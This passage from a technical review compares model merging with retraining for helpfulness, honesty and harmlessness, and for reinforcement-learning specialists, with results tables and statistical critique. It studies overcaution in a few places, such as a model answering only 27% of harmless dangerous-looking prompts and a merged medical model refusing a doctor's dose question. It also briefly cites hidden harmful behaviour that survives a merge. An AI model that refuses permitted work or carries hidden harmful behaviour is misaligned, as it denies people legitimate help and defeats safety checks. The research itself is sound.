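Most of the evidence that merged policies perform about as well as retrained ones comes from mathematics, coding and tool use, where one policy can be good at all three. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all apply to the same response, so merging has to resolve conflicts between them.

### Five specialists against one mixed dataset

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* contains the most direct comparison of merging and retraining. It starts from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and trains them further with DPO on ten preference datasets. The datasets fall into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, the paper trains one specialist on each group, and for retraining, it trains one model on a mixture of all the groups.

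One data mixture used proportions set by hand, another used data selected with a reward model called ArmoRM, and a third, Hummer, used GPT-4 to find and reduce conflicts between datasets. The merging methods were 12 existing ones that need no training, including rewarded soups and TIES, and a new one called RESM. RESM builds on TSVM, which splits each layer's task vector into ranked directions and adjusts them so that the specialists overlap less. RESM also weights each specialist by its unusually large changes and decides layer by layer how many directions to keep.

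The helpfulness score averages eight tests, seven of which cover mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and coding. Honesty is the share of answers to 500 prompts in which GPT-4 found nothing made up. Harmlessness averages two measures that pull in opposite directions: the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, and the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the model answers. The results for Llama 3 were:

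| Policy | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Mixture, proportions set by hand | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 |
| Mixture, ArmoRM | 59.9 | 55.5 | 92.1 | 42.1 |
| Mixture, Hummer | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Weight average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 |
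| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |

The published helpfulness averages for the ArmoRM and Hummer mixtures are higher than their individual scores imply, so the table uses recalculated averages for both. The researchers rank policies by their average percentage gain over the starting model on the three aims. RESM gained 15.0%, and Hummer gained 10.2% using the published average or 8.8% using the recalculated one.

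About three quarters of RESM's gain comes from harmlessness, all of it from refusing less often. But RESM gave unsafe responses to 10.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 8.8% for the starting model and 7.9% for the Hummer mixture. With 1,817 prompts, the 2.2-point gap between RESM and Hummer is more than twice its standard error. A developer worried about harmful answers could reasonably prefer the mixture, which also kept a small lead in helpfulness. RESM leads in honesty by 2.6 points, but with 500 prompts the standard error of that lead is about three points if the two models' errors are independent.

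Merging did better on Mistral:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mixture, Hummer | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Weight average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

RESM gave more safe responses than the mixture and also answered more harmless prompts. The mixture led on honesty by about three answers out of 500. The specialist trained on helpfulness with harmlessness had dropped to 50.6 on honesty, so merging it with the others avoided most of a large loss.

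### Were the two sides treated equally?

Merging and retraining used the same ten datasets. Each specialist trained for one epoch on its own group of datasets, so by the earlier DPO formula the five runs together take about as much compute as one run on all the data. Merging therefore looks better on compute than it did in the earlier count of runs, which assumed that every specialist needs as much data as a retrained model.

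When tuning the specialists, the researchers tried four values of β and two learning rates and kept the best of each, but they don't describe a similar search for the mixtures. Trying all eight settings for every specialist would take as much compute as eight runs on the full data. Preparing the ArmoRM and Hummer mixtures also takes compute, because a model has to judge the data first. The paper gives no training hours for either approach.

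Merging also had more attempts, with 13 methods against three mixtures, all compared on the final tests. The merging methods ranked differently on the two models. A combination of TIES and DELLA, which drops small changes at random, gained 11.1% on Llama 3 but only 0.7% on Mistral. Plain weight averaging gained less than the best mixture on both models. A developer who picks a merging method in advance shouldn't expect to match the best result in the table.

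A second experiment suggests that better retraining was possible. The researchers trained Llama 3 on three of the data groups one after another, without mixing them. The final model gave safe responses to 90.6% of harmful prompts and answered 71.6% of harmless ones. It was about as safe as RESM in the first table and refused harmless prompts slightly less often, but it scored five points lower on honesty. Merging specialists for the same three groups with RESM produced a model that gave safe responses to 89.3% of harmful prompts and answered 75.3% of harmless ones. The evidence supports merging as a competitive method for these aims, but it doesn't establish that merging beats well-tuned retraining.

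### Adding an aligned model to a domain expert

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) uses merging to make medical and financial models safer. Its method, MergeAlign, adds the task vectors of a domain expert and an aligned assistant to their shared base model at full strength (task arithmetic with both coefficients set to 1).

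The base model was Llama 3 8B, and the aligned assistant was Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For comparison, the team trained the experts on 7,000 preference pairs, using low-rank adapters with either DPO or ORPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. The safety columns show the percentage of safe responses to 659 adversarial prompts:

| Policy | Medical score | Safety, medical | Financial score | Safety, financial |
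|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Aligned assistant | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| Expert with DPO | 59.5 | 39.6 | 70.4 | 35.1 |
| Expert with ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8 | 74.1 | 49.6 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

On average, MergeAlign was nearly as safe as the assistant and nearly as knowledgeable as the experts, but scores on individual tests changed more. The merged financial model lost almost seven points on answering questions about financial reports and five on recognising names, and gained almost nine on judging the sentiment of financial phrases.

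The retrained models were weak baselines. DPO was meant to make the financial expert safer but made it less safe. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and mixing the two kinds could explain the result. On a second safety test, the medical expert scored 67.8% before preference training and 81.5% after ORPO with adapters. A more suitable dataset raised the adapter result to 86.1%, and full-weight ORPO on the original data reached 89.6%. MergeAlign scored 99.7% on that test, but it started with a model that Meta had already aligned in a much larger effort.

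The compute comparison also leaves out the safety training that went into the aligned model. A MergeAlign merge took three to four minutes on one A100 GPU, while the DPO run would take only about two GPU-hours, assuming 500 tokens per sequence and 40% utilisation. MergeAlign's main advantage is that it reuses expensive safety training that a developer could not easily repeat. A developer without access to a well-aligned model from the same base would have to train one first.

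Neither safety test penalises needless refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also the starting model in the first table above, where it answered only 27% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. A merged medical model could inherit this tendency and refuse a doctor's question about a lethal dose, yet still score 98%.

Results also varied by domain. With Qwen2.5 models, Thakkar and colleagues made a coding expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but a merged mathematics expert got worse at both safety and mathematics. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to parameter changes.

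### The alignment tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much preference training reduced OpenLLaMA-3B's other skills, a loss known as the alignment tax. The researchers repeatedly generated several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

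The simplest remedy is to average the models from before and after this training, with weight α on the trained model and 1 − α on the original.

This is another way of replacing retraining. If the parameters are close, averaging them is nearly the same as averaging the two models' logits. If the trained model also fits the exact solution from the first section, the result is

$$\pi_\alpha\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi^{\alpha}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,r}{\beta}\right)$$

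Setting α to 0.2 has roughly the same effect as a new training run with five times the KL penalty, β. A developer can test five values of α with one training run, but would need five runs to test five values of β.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, low-rank adapters and distillation from the original model. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than nearly all of these methods. On two of three groups of tests, it also beat mixing pre-training text into the updates, even when there was four times as much of that text as preference data.

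They recommend α = 0.2, which in their formula keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, and report that this reduces the tax without lowering the reward. This result is surprisingly good, so developers should test several values before relying on it. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the other skills. They attribute this to both kinds of task using similar low-level features, such as word representations.

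They then gave three blocks of layers separate coefficients. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained chat model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic preference test, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the 1.2-point gain could be noise, but there is no sign that the averaging reduced reward.

### What interpolation gives up

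In a later study, merging gave up more reward. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs and merged each with its earlier version. In each pair of columns, the first is an average over general benchmarks and the second is the AlpacaEval score:

| Policy | Qwen1.5 1.8B, general | AlpacaEval | Qwen1.5 7B, general | AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, general | AlpacaEval |
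|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 10.7 | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| After DPO | 41.8 | 4.8 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 24.1 |
| Linear merge | 42.0 | 3.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 24.1 |
| TIES merge | 41.7 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 24.3 |
| Merging during training | 42.3 | 4.8 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 59.3 | 25.7 |

Linear merging left both Qwen models with lower preference scores than they had before DPO. Sampling noise is probably part of the reason, since an interpolated model would normally score between the two models it combines. The Llama 3 merges lost no preference score.

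DPO did not lower the average benchmark score of any of these models, so there was little lost performance to recover overall. Some individual skills did get worse. For example, the larger Qwen model lost 3.3 points on a test of whether it switches languages mid-response, and the TIES merge recovered 2.5 of them. Interpolation makes sense when a developer has measured a loss like this, but as a routine last step it may lose preference gains without any benefit.

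Lu and colleagues got better results when they merged at every training step. Their optimizer adds a very small part of the task vector from supervised fine-tuning to each update, and randomly drops entries from both. This pulls the policy toward its earlier skills during DPO. When they merged less often, preference scores fell toward those of ordinary DPO.

This method improves the training run but does not remove the need for one. It also needs an extra copy of the supervised task vector in memory, about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it works with adapters only if the earlier stage used them too. With IPO, a variant of DPO, however, it lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0.

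### Averaged models as a reference policy

An averaged model can also serve as the reference policy for the KL penalty. In *SALSA* (also presented as *Model Soup for Better RLHF*), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged them. They then ran PPO from one of the two models, with the average as the reference policy.

This method combines the two routes, since the developer merges models to build the reference and then trains with PPO. Before PPO, the averaged model earned a higher reward than either of the models merged to make it. PPO also worked best with a much weaker penalty when it used the averaged reference (β = 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary reference). With the ordinary reference, PPO produced gibberish at 0.01.

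Across three models and three sets of prompts, the method won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. Its lead was more than twice the standard error in five of the nine tests. In most of these tests, ordinary PPO barely improved on the fine-tuned models, so it was not very hard to beat.

The method requires a second supervised run, which takes about 6 H100-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model making one pass through 200,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That is nearly as much compute as the earlier PPO example used. Both models were trained for the same goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether averaging a model specialized for helpfulness with one specialized for harmlessness would produce a good reference model.

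With a strong penalty, responses shrank toward zero length, because an empty response has no divergence from any reference. Ordinary PPO starts with zero divergence, but here the policy starts some distance from its reference, so it can lower the penalty immediately by writing less.

Chegini and colleagues also tried penalising the average of the divergences from the two original models. This is equivalent to using the product of the two models' predictions as the reference, the same product that multi-objective decoding uses. The model trained this way won slightly under half of its comparisons with ordinary PPO. That shortfall is within the noise, so it is weak support for their conclusion that averaging the weights is essential.

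### How merging can weaken safety

A merge can lose safety in several ways. One of the models may not have been very safe to begin with, and it can pass its unsafe behaviour on to the merged model. The medical expert model, for example, gave unsafe responses to 70% of adversarial prompts. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* cites two 2024 studies of this problem, one of them about hidden harmful behaviour that survives a merge.

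Averaging can also make an aligned model less safe. Thakkar and colleagues used spherical interpolation to merge the medical expert with the aligned assistant at different weights. With 70% of the weight on the expert, the merged model scored 62.1 on medicine and gave safe responses 79.4% of the time. With 70% on the assistant, it scored 61.7 and gave safe responses 88.5% of the time. A developer who chose between these weights by medical score alone would gain 0.4 points but raise the share of unsafe responses from 11.5% to 20.6%.

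Keeping the alignment vector at full strength avoided this dilution in medicine and finance and added only minutes of compute, but it failed for mathematics. In that case, randomly dropping half of each task vector's entries before merging improved both safety and mathematical performance, but still did not produce a good model. Dropping entries takes almost no compute itself, but it adds another setting to search over.

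Including safety in the search for coefficients takes more compute. In the earlier example of 66 merges, using the 3,136 harmlessness prompts from the first experiment would raise this from about 0.7 GPU-hours to 2.3. Testing only the ten best candidates would take about 20 minutes.

Another option is a short round of preference training after merging, which would take a few GPU-hours at this scale. It could bring back some of the alignment tax, and the weak DPO and ORPO results above suggest it may not restore much safety.

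### Tests for a merged assistant

The developer should compare the merged and retrained models separately on unsafe responses and needless refusals. RESM's large gain in answering outweighed its small loss in safety, so a single harmlessness score didn't show the loss.

Small differences in safety take many prompts to detect. If both models are safe about 90% of the time and their errors are independent, 1,817 prompts give a margin of error of about two percentage points on the difference between them, and about 7,200 prompts narrow it to one point. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed if both tend to fail on the same ones.

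Separate averages also don't show whether one response meets several aims at once. A model that is safe on 90% of prompts and helpful on 90% could be both safe and helpful on anywhere from 80% to 90% of them. The developer should score the same responses on all three aims and include prompts where the aims conflict. Human judges should check a sample, since GPT-4 labelled most of the training data in the first experiment and also judged honesty. In the earlier Personalized Soups experiment, GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about whether merging was better.

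A merged model needs tests for the hazards of its intended domain as well as for the alignment tax. Thakkar and colleagues list domain-specific safety tests as future work, so their results do not show how a merged medical model handles dangerous medical requests.

The experiments in this section used models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, most released in 2023 or 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for these three aims on a 2026 model. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and the failed mathematics merge is a reason to retest their reasoning and safety after merging.

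## Merging policies trained by large-scale reinforcement learning

In the five-domain experiments described earlier, merged reinforcement learning specialists scored about as well as a jointly trained model. Other teams have merged published models of the same kind and produced a model worse than the checkpoint the originals started from. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by measuring how training changed each specialist's parameters.

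### Distance, cosine and overlap

Most of these studies measure distance, cosine and overlap. Distance is the length of a task vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine compares the directions of two task vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Overlap is the share of changed parameters that both specialists changed. The studies usually count only changes larger than 0.00001.

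Two specialists' updates can have a cosine of 0 whether they overlap completely or not at all. Suppose the updates to four parameters are (3, 4, 0, 0) in one specialist and (4, −3, 0, 0) in the other. Both specialists changed the same two parameters, but the cosine is 0 because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. If the second specialist's update were (0, 0, 3, 4), the cosine would still be 0, but there would be no overlap.

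A cosine near zero means that the two sets of changes don't cancel, but they can still do harm. Suppose a developer adds both task vectors to the checkpoint at full strength. The merged model is then the first specialist plus τ₂. If the first specialist was at the minimum of its own loss, where the curvature matrix is H₁, that loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\tau_2^{\top}H_1\,\tau_2$$

In this formula, the increase depends on how far the second specialist moved and how sensitive the first task is to movement in that direction, not on the cosine.

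*USA* (2026), a paper on distilling language agents from several domains, gives a more general limit on how much a merge can raise a specialist's loss. To second order, the increase is at most half the largest curvature of the loss times the squared distance between the specialist and the merged model. This bound is the main theoretical argument for the closeness hypothesis, which predicts that specialists merge well if they have stayed near their shared checkpoint.

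### Two specialists on AppWorld

S. Aaron McClendon compared merging with joint training in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. He trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated apps and hidden unit tests check the result. One specialist was trained only on tasks of difficulty 1, another on difficulty 2, and a joint model on both. For all three, he trained low-rank adapters with the same critic-free method, using six attempts per task for about ten iterations.

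McClendon then merged the specialists with TIES and with RAM+, which the next experiment introduced. The first three columns give the percentage of tasks completed, and the last gives the average share of unit tests passed:

| Policy | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | All 168 tasks | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.8 | 2.1 | 6.6 | – |
| Difficulty-1 specialist | 31.6 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 0.379 |
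| Difficulty-2 specialist | 29.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.523 |
| Joint training | 36.8 | 10.4 | 16.1 | 0.539 |
| TIES merge | 35.1 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 36.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 0.459 |

The test also included 63 tasks of difficulty 3, but no model solved more than one of them. On completed tasks, neither merge differed significantly from joint training (p = 0.66 for TIES and 1.00 for RAM+).

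The specialists' task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.10. About 65% of the changed parameters overlapped, mainly because both adapters modified the same matrices. Where both specialists changed a parameter, the changes had the same sign 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Random adapters would also be nearly at right angles, so McClendon checked how much of the specialists' cosine came from training. Pairs of random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from the same run reached about 0.8. The specialists' cosine rose from 0.002 after one training iteration to 0.103 after nine. The specialists had therefore learned a little in common, but most of what each learned was separate.

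Stopping training earlier would have lowered the cosine, but only because the merged specialist would have been weaker. This makes a low cosine a problematic target, since an untrained model has no task vector to cause interference.

### Why "not distinguishable" is weaker than "equal"

The joint model completed 27 tasks and the RAM+ merge completed 26, but they had only 13 in common. The joint model alone completed 14, and the merge alone completed 13. A normal approximation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of −5.5 to +6.7 percentage points for the joint model's advantage.

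A deficit of 6.7 points would be large here because joint training gained only 9.5 points over the starting model. The merge could be losing about 70% of that gain without the test detecting it. The test also found no significant difference between the joint model and the difficulty-2 specialist alone (p = 0.56), so it can't show that merging is a full replacement for joint training.

To claim that two models are equal, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and then show that the confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. This would take at least 1,500 tasks for a limit of two points and models that disagree as often as these. Each model in this experiment came from a single training run, so the interval doesn't include variation between runs.

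Under partial-credit scoring, which gives more information per task, the joint model scored significantly higher than both merges (p = 0.001 for TIES and 0.005 for RAM+). The merges scored close to the two specialists' average of 0.451. Choosing the better specialist for each task would have scored 0.581.

McClendon warns against reading this as lost capability, partly because the merges completed more tasks than the difficulty-2 specialist but scored lower on partial credit. However, they completed only one to three more tasks than the specialist, and the joint model beat both merges on both measures. The partial scores are therefore some evidence that joint training was better, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm it.

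The training was also short. Reward started falling after the fifth iteration for both specialists, so the merges used checkpoints from that point. The result is weak evidence about how specialists trained for hundreds of steps would merge.

### Keeping changes that only one specialist made

Averaging three specialist models equally keeps only a third of each model's change to a parameter, even when the other two did not change that parameter. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* calls this signal dilution and proposes Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) to avoid it.

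RAM averages a change only over the specialists that made one, so a change made by a single specialist stays at full strength. RAM+ then enlarges these unique changes to compensate for what averaging removes elsewhere. With ρ as the number of a specialist's shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones, the scaling factor is

$$\lambda=1+0.1\times\min(\rho,\,2)$$

The experiment merged three published agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coding agent had changed 3.2% of its parameters, the tool-use agent 46.2% and the long-context memory agent 54.3%. Of the coding agent's changes, 6.3% were unique, so its ratio of shared to unique changes is about 15 and RAM+ uses the maximum factor of 1.2. Of the memory agent's changes, 47.5% were unique, so RAM+ uses a factor of 1.11.

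To test whether dilution matters, the team added only one agent's unique changes to the starting model. This improved performance in the agent's own domain and barely affected the others. Scaling the same changes to a third of their strength gave a much smaller improvement.

Averages over 12 tests favoured RAM. The recovery rates below follow from the published scores:

| Policy | Average score | Recovery rate |
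|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.70 | 0% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 64.43 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.28 | 61% |
| TIES | 60.02 | 72% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 63.33 | 93% |
| RAM | 64.82 | 102% |
| RAM+ | 66.55 | 113% |

RAM+'s lead over the specialists is less secure than it looks in the table. About half of it comes from one tool-use test, where the merged model scored 70.83 and the specialist 58.33. Scores on this test are multiples of 1/24, which implies that it has 24 tasks and that the merged model solved three more than the specialist. The reported scaling strength was also the best of five that the team tried on these same tests. RAM's advantage over plain task arithmetic is much larger, so the evidence for dilution is stronger than the evidence that merging improves on specialists.

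The main results include no jointly trained model. In the AppWorld experiment, which did have one, RAM+ completed only two more tasks than TIES. McClendon attributes the small difference to the adapters, which overlap so much that RAM treats most changes as shared and averages them, even where the two specialists learned unrelated things.

### Published mathematics models that merged badly

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, report a much worse outcome. They merged pairs of published models, most of them trained on mathematics. Their main comparison starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one pair of models trained by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems:

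| Policy | GSM8K, RL pair | MATH, RL pair | GSM8K, supervised pair | MATH, supervised pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| First parent | 87.3 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 71.5 |
| Second parent | 90.8 | 80.1 | 86.2 | 45.5 |
| Weight average | 82.4 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 71.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.7 | 54.3 | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| RAM | 73.0 | 53.5 | – | – |
| SAR-Merging | 86.6 | 70.8 | – | – |

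Averaging the reinforcement learning models produced a model that scored 8.5 points below their starting checkpoint on MATH. The average of the supervised models beat both of its parents on GSM8K. On MATH, it scored 13.4 points above the parents' mean score, mostly because the second parent was so weak, and only 0.4 points above the first parent.

The reinforcement learning models in the table had changed 14% and 23% of their parameters, while the supervised ones had changed 97% and 78%. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the two reinforcement learning models' changes were almost at right angles in every layer. They argue that each run finds its own fragile shortcut to better answers and that averaging disrupts both, so the changes can interfere even though they are sparse.

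To support this explanation, they projected the activations of one layer in their 1.5-billion-parameter models onto two dimensions. The merged supervised model's activations fell in a region shared with its parents', while those of the merged reinforcement learning model fell in an unstable area between dense regions. This fits the explanation, but a two-dimensional projection of one layer omits most of what the network computes.

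The average performed worse than the starting model and both parents. The near-right angle between the parents' changes can't fully explain this, because the AppWorld specialists' changes were also nearly at right angles and their merges beat the starting model. Dilution can't fully explain it either. If halving each parent's changes simply halved their effect, the average would perform somewhere between the starting model and the parents.

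RAM, which avoids diluting the changes made in training, scored below plain averaging on both tests for all three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. At 1.5 billion parameters, it beat averaging in five of six comparisons, so neither keeping the changes at full strength nor diluting them was reliably better.

When two specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, SAR-Merging, the team's own method, uses the Fisher information to estimate which specialist's predictions are more sensitive to that parameter and keeps that specialist's change. For other parameters, it adds the changes together, randomly dropping some of the small ones that only one specialist made. This recovered most of the loss, but on MATH all three merged 7-billion-parameter models still scored below the starting model, and a developer would have done better to use either specialist unmerged.

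Results for smaller models were more mixed. Every method of merging two supervised 1.5-billion-parameter models scored below the parents' average on MATH. Task arithmetic beat the parents' average on GSM8K for two of the three reinforcement learning pairs. The contrast between the two kinds of training is much clearer at 7 billion parameters, but there it depends on a single supervised pair.

Some of the measured losses may also be formatting failures. The coding model that the team merged with a mathematics model scored 57.3% on MATH but 4.8% on the easier GSM8K. A model that can solve competition problems can normally do school arithmetic, so the grader probably failed to extract many of its answers. Merging can disrupt the format of a model's answers as well as its reasoning, and these scores don't separate the two effects. Grading code does not depend on extracting a final number, however,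 and the same pair still lost more than half of its HumanEval score under every method except SAR-Merging.

### A controlled comparison with the opposite result

Published models differ in their data, algorithms and training length. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, removed many of these differences by training their own specialists from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one supervised and one reinforcement learning specialist for each of five tasks: mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. They merged pairs of specialists trained by the same method and tested each merged model on both specialists' tasks.

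| Merging method | Supervised, average score | Loss | Reinforcement learning, average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 65.1 | – | 72.2 | – |
| Weight average | 47.9 | 26% | 60.1 | 17% |
| TIES | 49.9 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |
| Task arithmetic | 50.6 | 22% | 66.2 | 8% |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 23% | 67.1 | 7% |

The supervised losses here are larger than the published 18% to 22%, because the published average before merging is lower than the five task scores imply. Logic puzzles account for much of the loss. Without them, the supervised specialists lose about 11% when merged with TIES, and the reinforcement learning specialists lose about 2%.

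The difference held for three reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, and for three base models. With the largest, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, merging the reinforcement learning specialists with TIES lost almost no performance on mathematics, coding and instruction following.

Ren and colleagues attribute much of this to smaller updates. For mathematics, supervised training on a fixed dataset moved the parameters a distance of 6.50, supervised training on the model's own responses moved them 2.36, and reinforcement learning moved them 0.78. The second result suggests that a model changes less when it learns from its own responses, which already have a fairly high probability.

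Reinforcement learning updates also shrink as the model improves. If a response earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and the policy succeeds with probability p, the average distance between a response's reward and the expected reward is 2p(1−p). This distance is 0.5 at a 50% success rate but only 0.095 at 95%, so each response changes the model much less. GRPO's rescaling of rewards weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, as the average distance still falls from 1 to 0.44 over the same range.

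The experiment contradicts the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models hard to merge. It doesn't show that merging matches joint reinforcement learning, because it compares two kinds of specialist.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Most of the pairs in *Sparsity Curse* had trained on the same subject, and models that learned different ways to solve the same problems may conflict at many steps of a solution. But sharing a subject can't explain why its pair of mathematics and coding models also merged badly. Differences in training recipe may also matter, though they don't always prevent a good merge. RAM successfully merged three agents that came from different teams and used different algorithms.

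No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to train several specialists on one subject and several on different subjects, using the same recipe but different training lengths, then compare every merge with a joint training run.

### Does closeness predict success?

The update sizes in Ren and colleagues' experiment support the closeness hypothesis, since specialists with smaller updates merged better. The hypothesis is also supported by the industrial experiment described earlier, in which specialists from long training pipelines kept only 24% to 42% of their gains after merging. But in both experiments, the training method or the training data changed along with distance.

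Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, examined distance across many more merges. For each of four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 12 published fine-tuned versions, merged two to 12 of them at a time, and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks. The versions were trained for various objectives, so the study does not specifically test reinforcement learning.

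Only task arithmetic gave steady gains. With two models, it did no better than the base model on average. With all 12, it did about one point better, while TIES gained about 0.1 points.

Two methods that restructure the task vectors before adding them produced merged models that were usually between 100 and more than 300 units from the base model, while the other methods' models generally stayed within 50. When the two methods merged 12 models, the results scored 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model on average.

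This fits the hypothesis, but the two methods also changed the direction of the task vectors, so distance may not have caused the losses. The study also tests whether a merged model keeps or improves the base model's general abilities. A merge that leaves the base model unchanged can't damage those abilities, but it can't add a specialist's skill either. One method, Model Stock, stayed so close to the base model that its scores hardly changed.

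In the earlier five-domain experiments, the equal average lost most of the specialists' gains because it stayed too close to the starting model, moving less than task arithmetic did. The best merge moves far enough to preserve the specialists' skills but stays within the region where the task vectors still have roughly their original effects.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, describe this region mathematically. For a model with parameters θ near specialist d, the KL divergence between their predictions is approximately

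$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_d)^{\top}F_d(\theta-\theta_d)$$

F_d is the Fisher information of specialist d on its own prompts. Adding these terms with a weight p_d for each domain gives an approximation of the multi-teacher distillation loss, and its minimum is

$$\theta^*=\Big(\sum_d p_dF_d\Big)^{-1}\sum_d p_dF_d\,\theta_d$$

This is the Fisher-weighted merge mentioned earlier, and to this order of approximation it is also the optimum for distillation. The error grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance makes it about eight times as large.

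The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute, so Liu and colleagues search only for one coefficient per task vector, using the specialists' probabilities on unlabelled prompts. They choose the coefficients that minimize the largest approximation error across domains. On the three specialists from the Open-MOPD experiment, this merge scored 32.52, compared with 30.93 for a student distilled for 600 steps.

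They also propose a check on whether a merge is still inside the useful region. To first order, a merged model with coefficients α satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{merged}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\approx\;\sum_d\alpha_d\log\frac{\pi_d}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A developer can compute both sides for a sample of tokens and measure how well the right side predicts the left. In one test, the prediction explained 93.5% of the variance at a merge scale of 0.75 but only 55.7% at 1.50. This supports a version of the closeness hypothesis based on comparing predictions instead of raw distances. This version is also easier to apply, because nobody knows in advance whether a distance of 50 is large for a particular model.

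Raw distance is somewhat predictive of the loss from merging. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) merged pairs of fine-tuned BERT models, which are small text classifiers. For merges weighted by Fisher information, the rank correlation between squared distance and the loss from merging was 0.61. A measure that also accounted for curvature had a slightly lower correlation of 0.53.

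But in 73 of the paper's 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the specialist. A distance penalty is never negative, so it can't predict such gains. They are possible because a specialist is rarely exactly at the minimum of its loss on new data, and another specialist's changes may happen to move it closer.

The direction in which merging moves a model matters as well as the distance. Ren and colleagues moved their specialists the same distance toward a merged model and in random directions. The random moves had little effect on either kind of specialist, but moving toward the merged model clearly harmed the supervised ones. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) similarly found that none of 28 measures of how two models relate, including distance and cosine, predicted merging success well enough on its own, so the paper combines them.

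*Sparsity Curse* doesn't establish whether its 7-billion-parameter models stayed close to their checkpoint, because its main analysis reports the share of parameters that changed, not the length of the task vectors. A few large changes can move a model farther than many small ones. The results do show that sparsity doesn't guarantee a good merge.

### From verifiable rewards to preference rewards

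The reinforcement learning experiments above mostly used rewards from automatic checks, and their specialists usually answered different prompts. For helpfulness and harmlessness, opposing changes may instead reflect the conflict between the objectives, as noted for TIES, and letting the changes cancel may be the right compromise.

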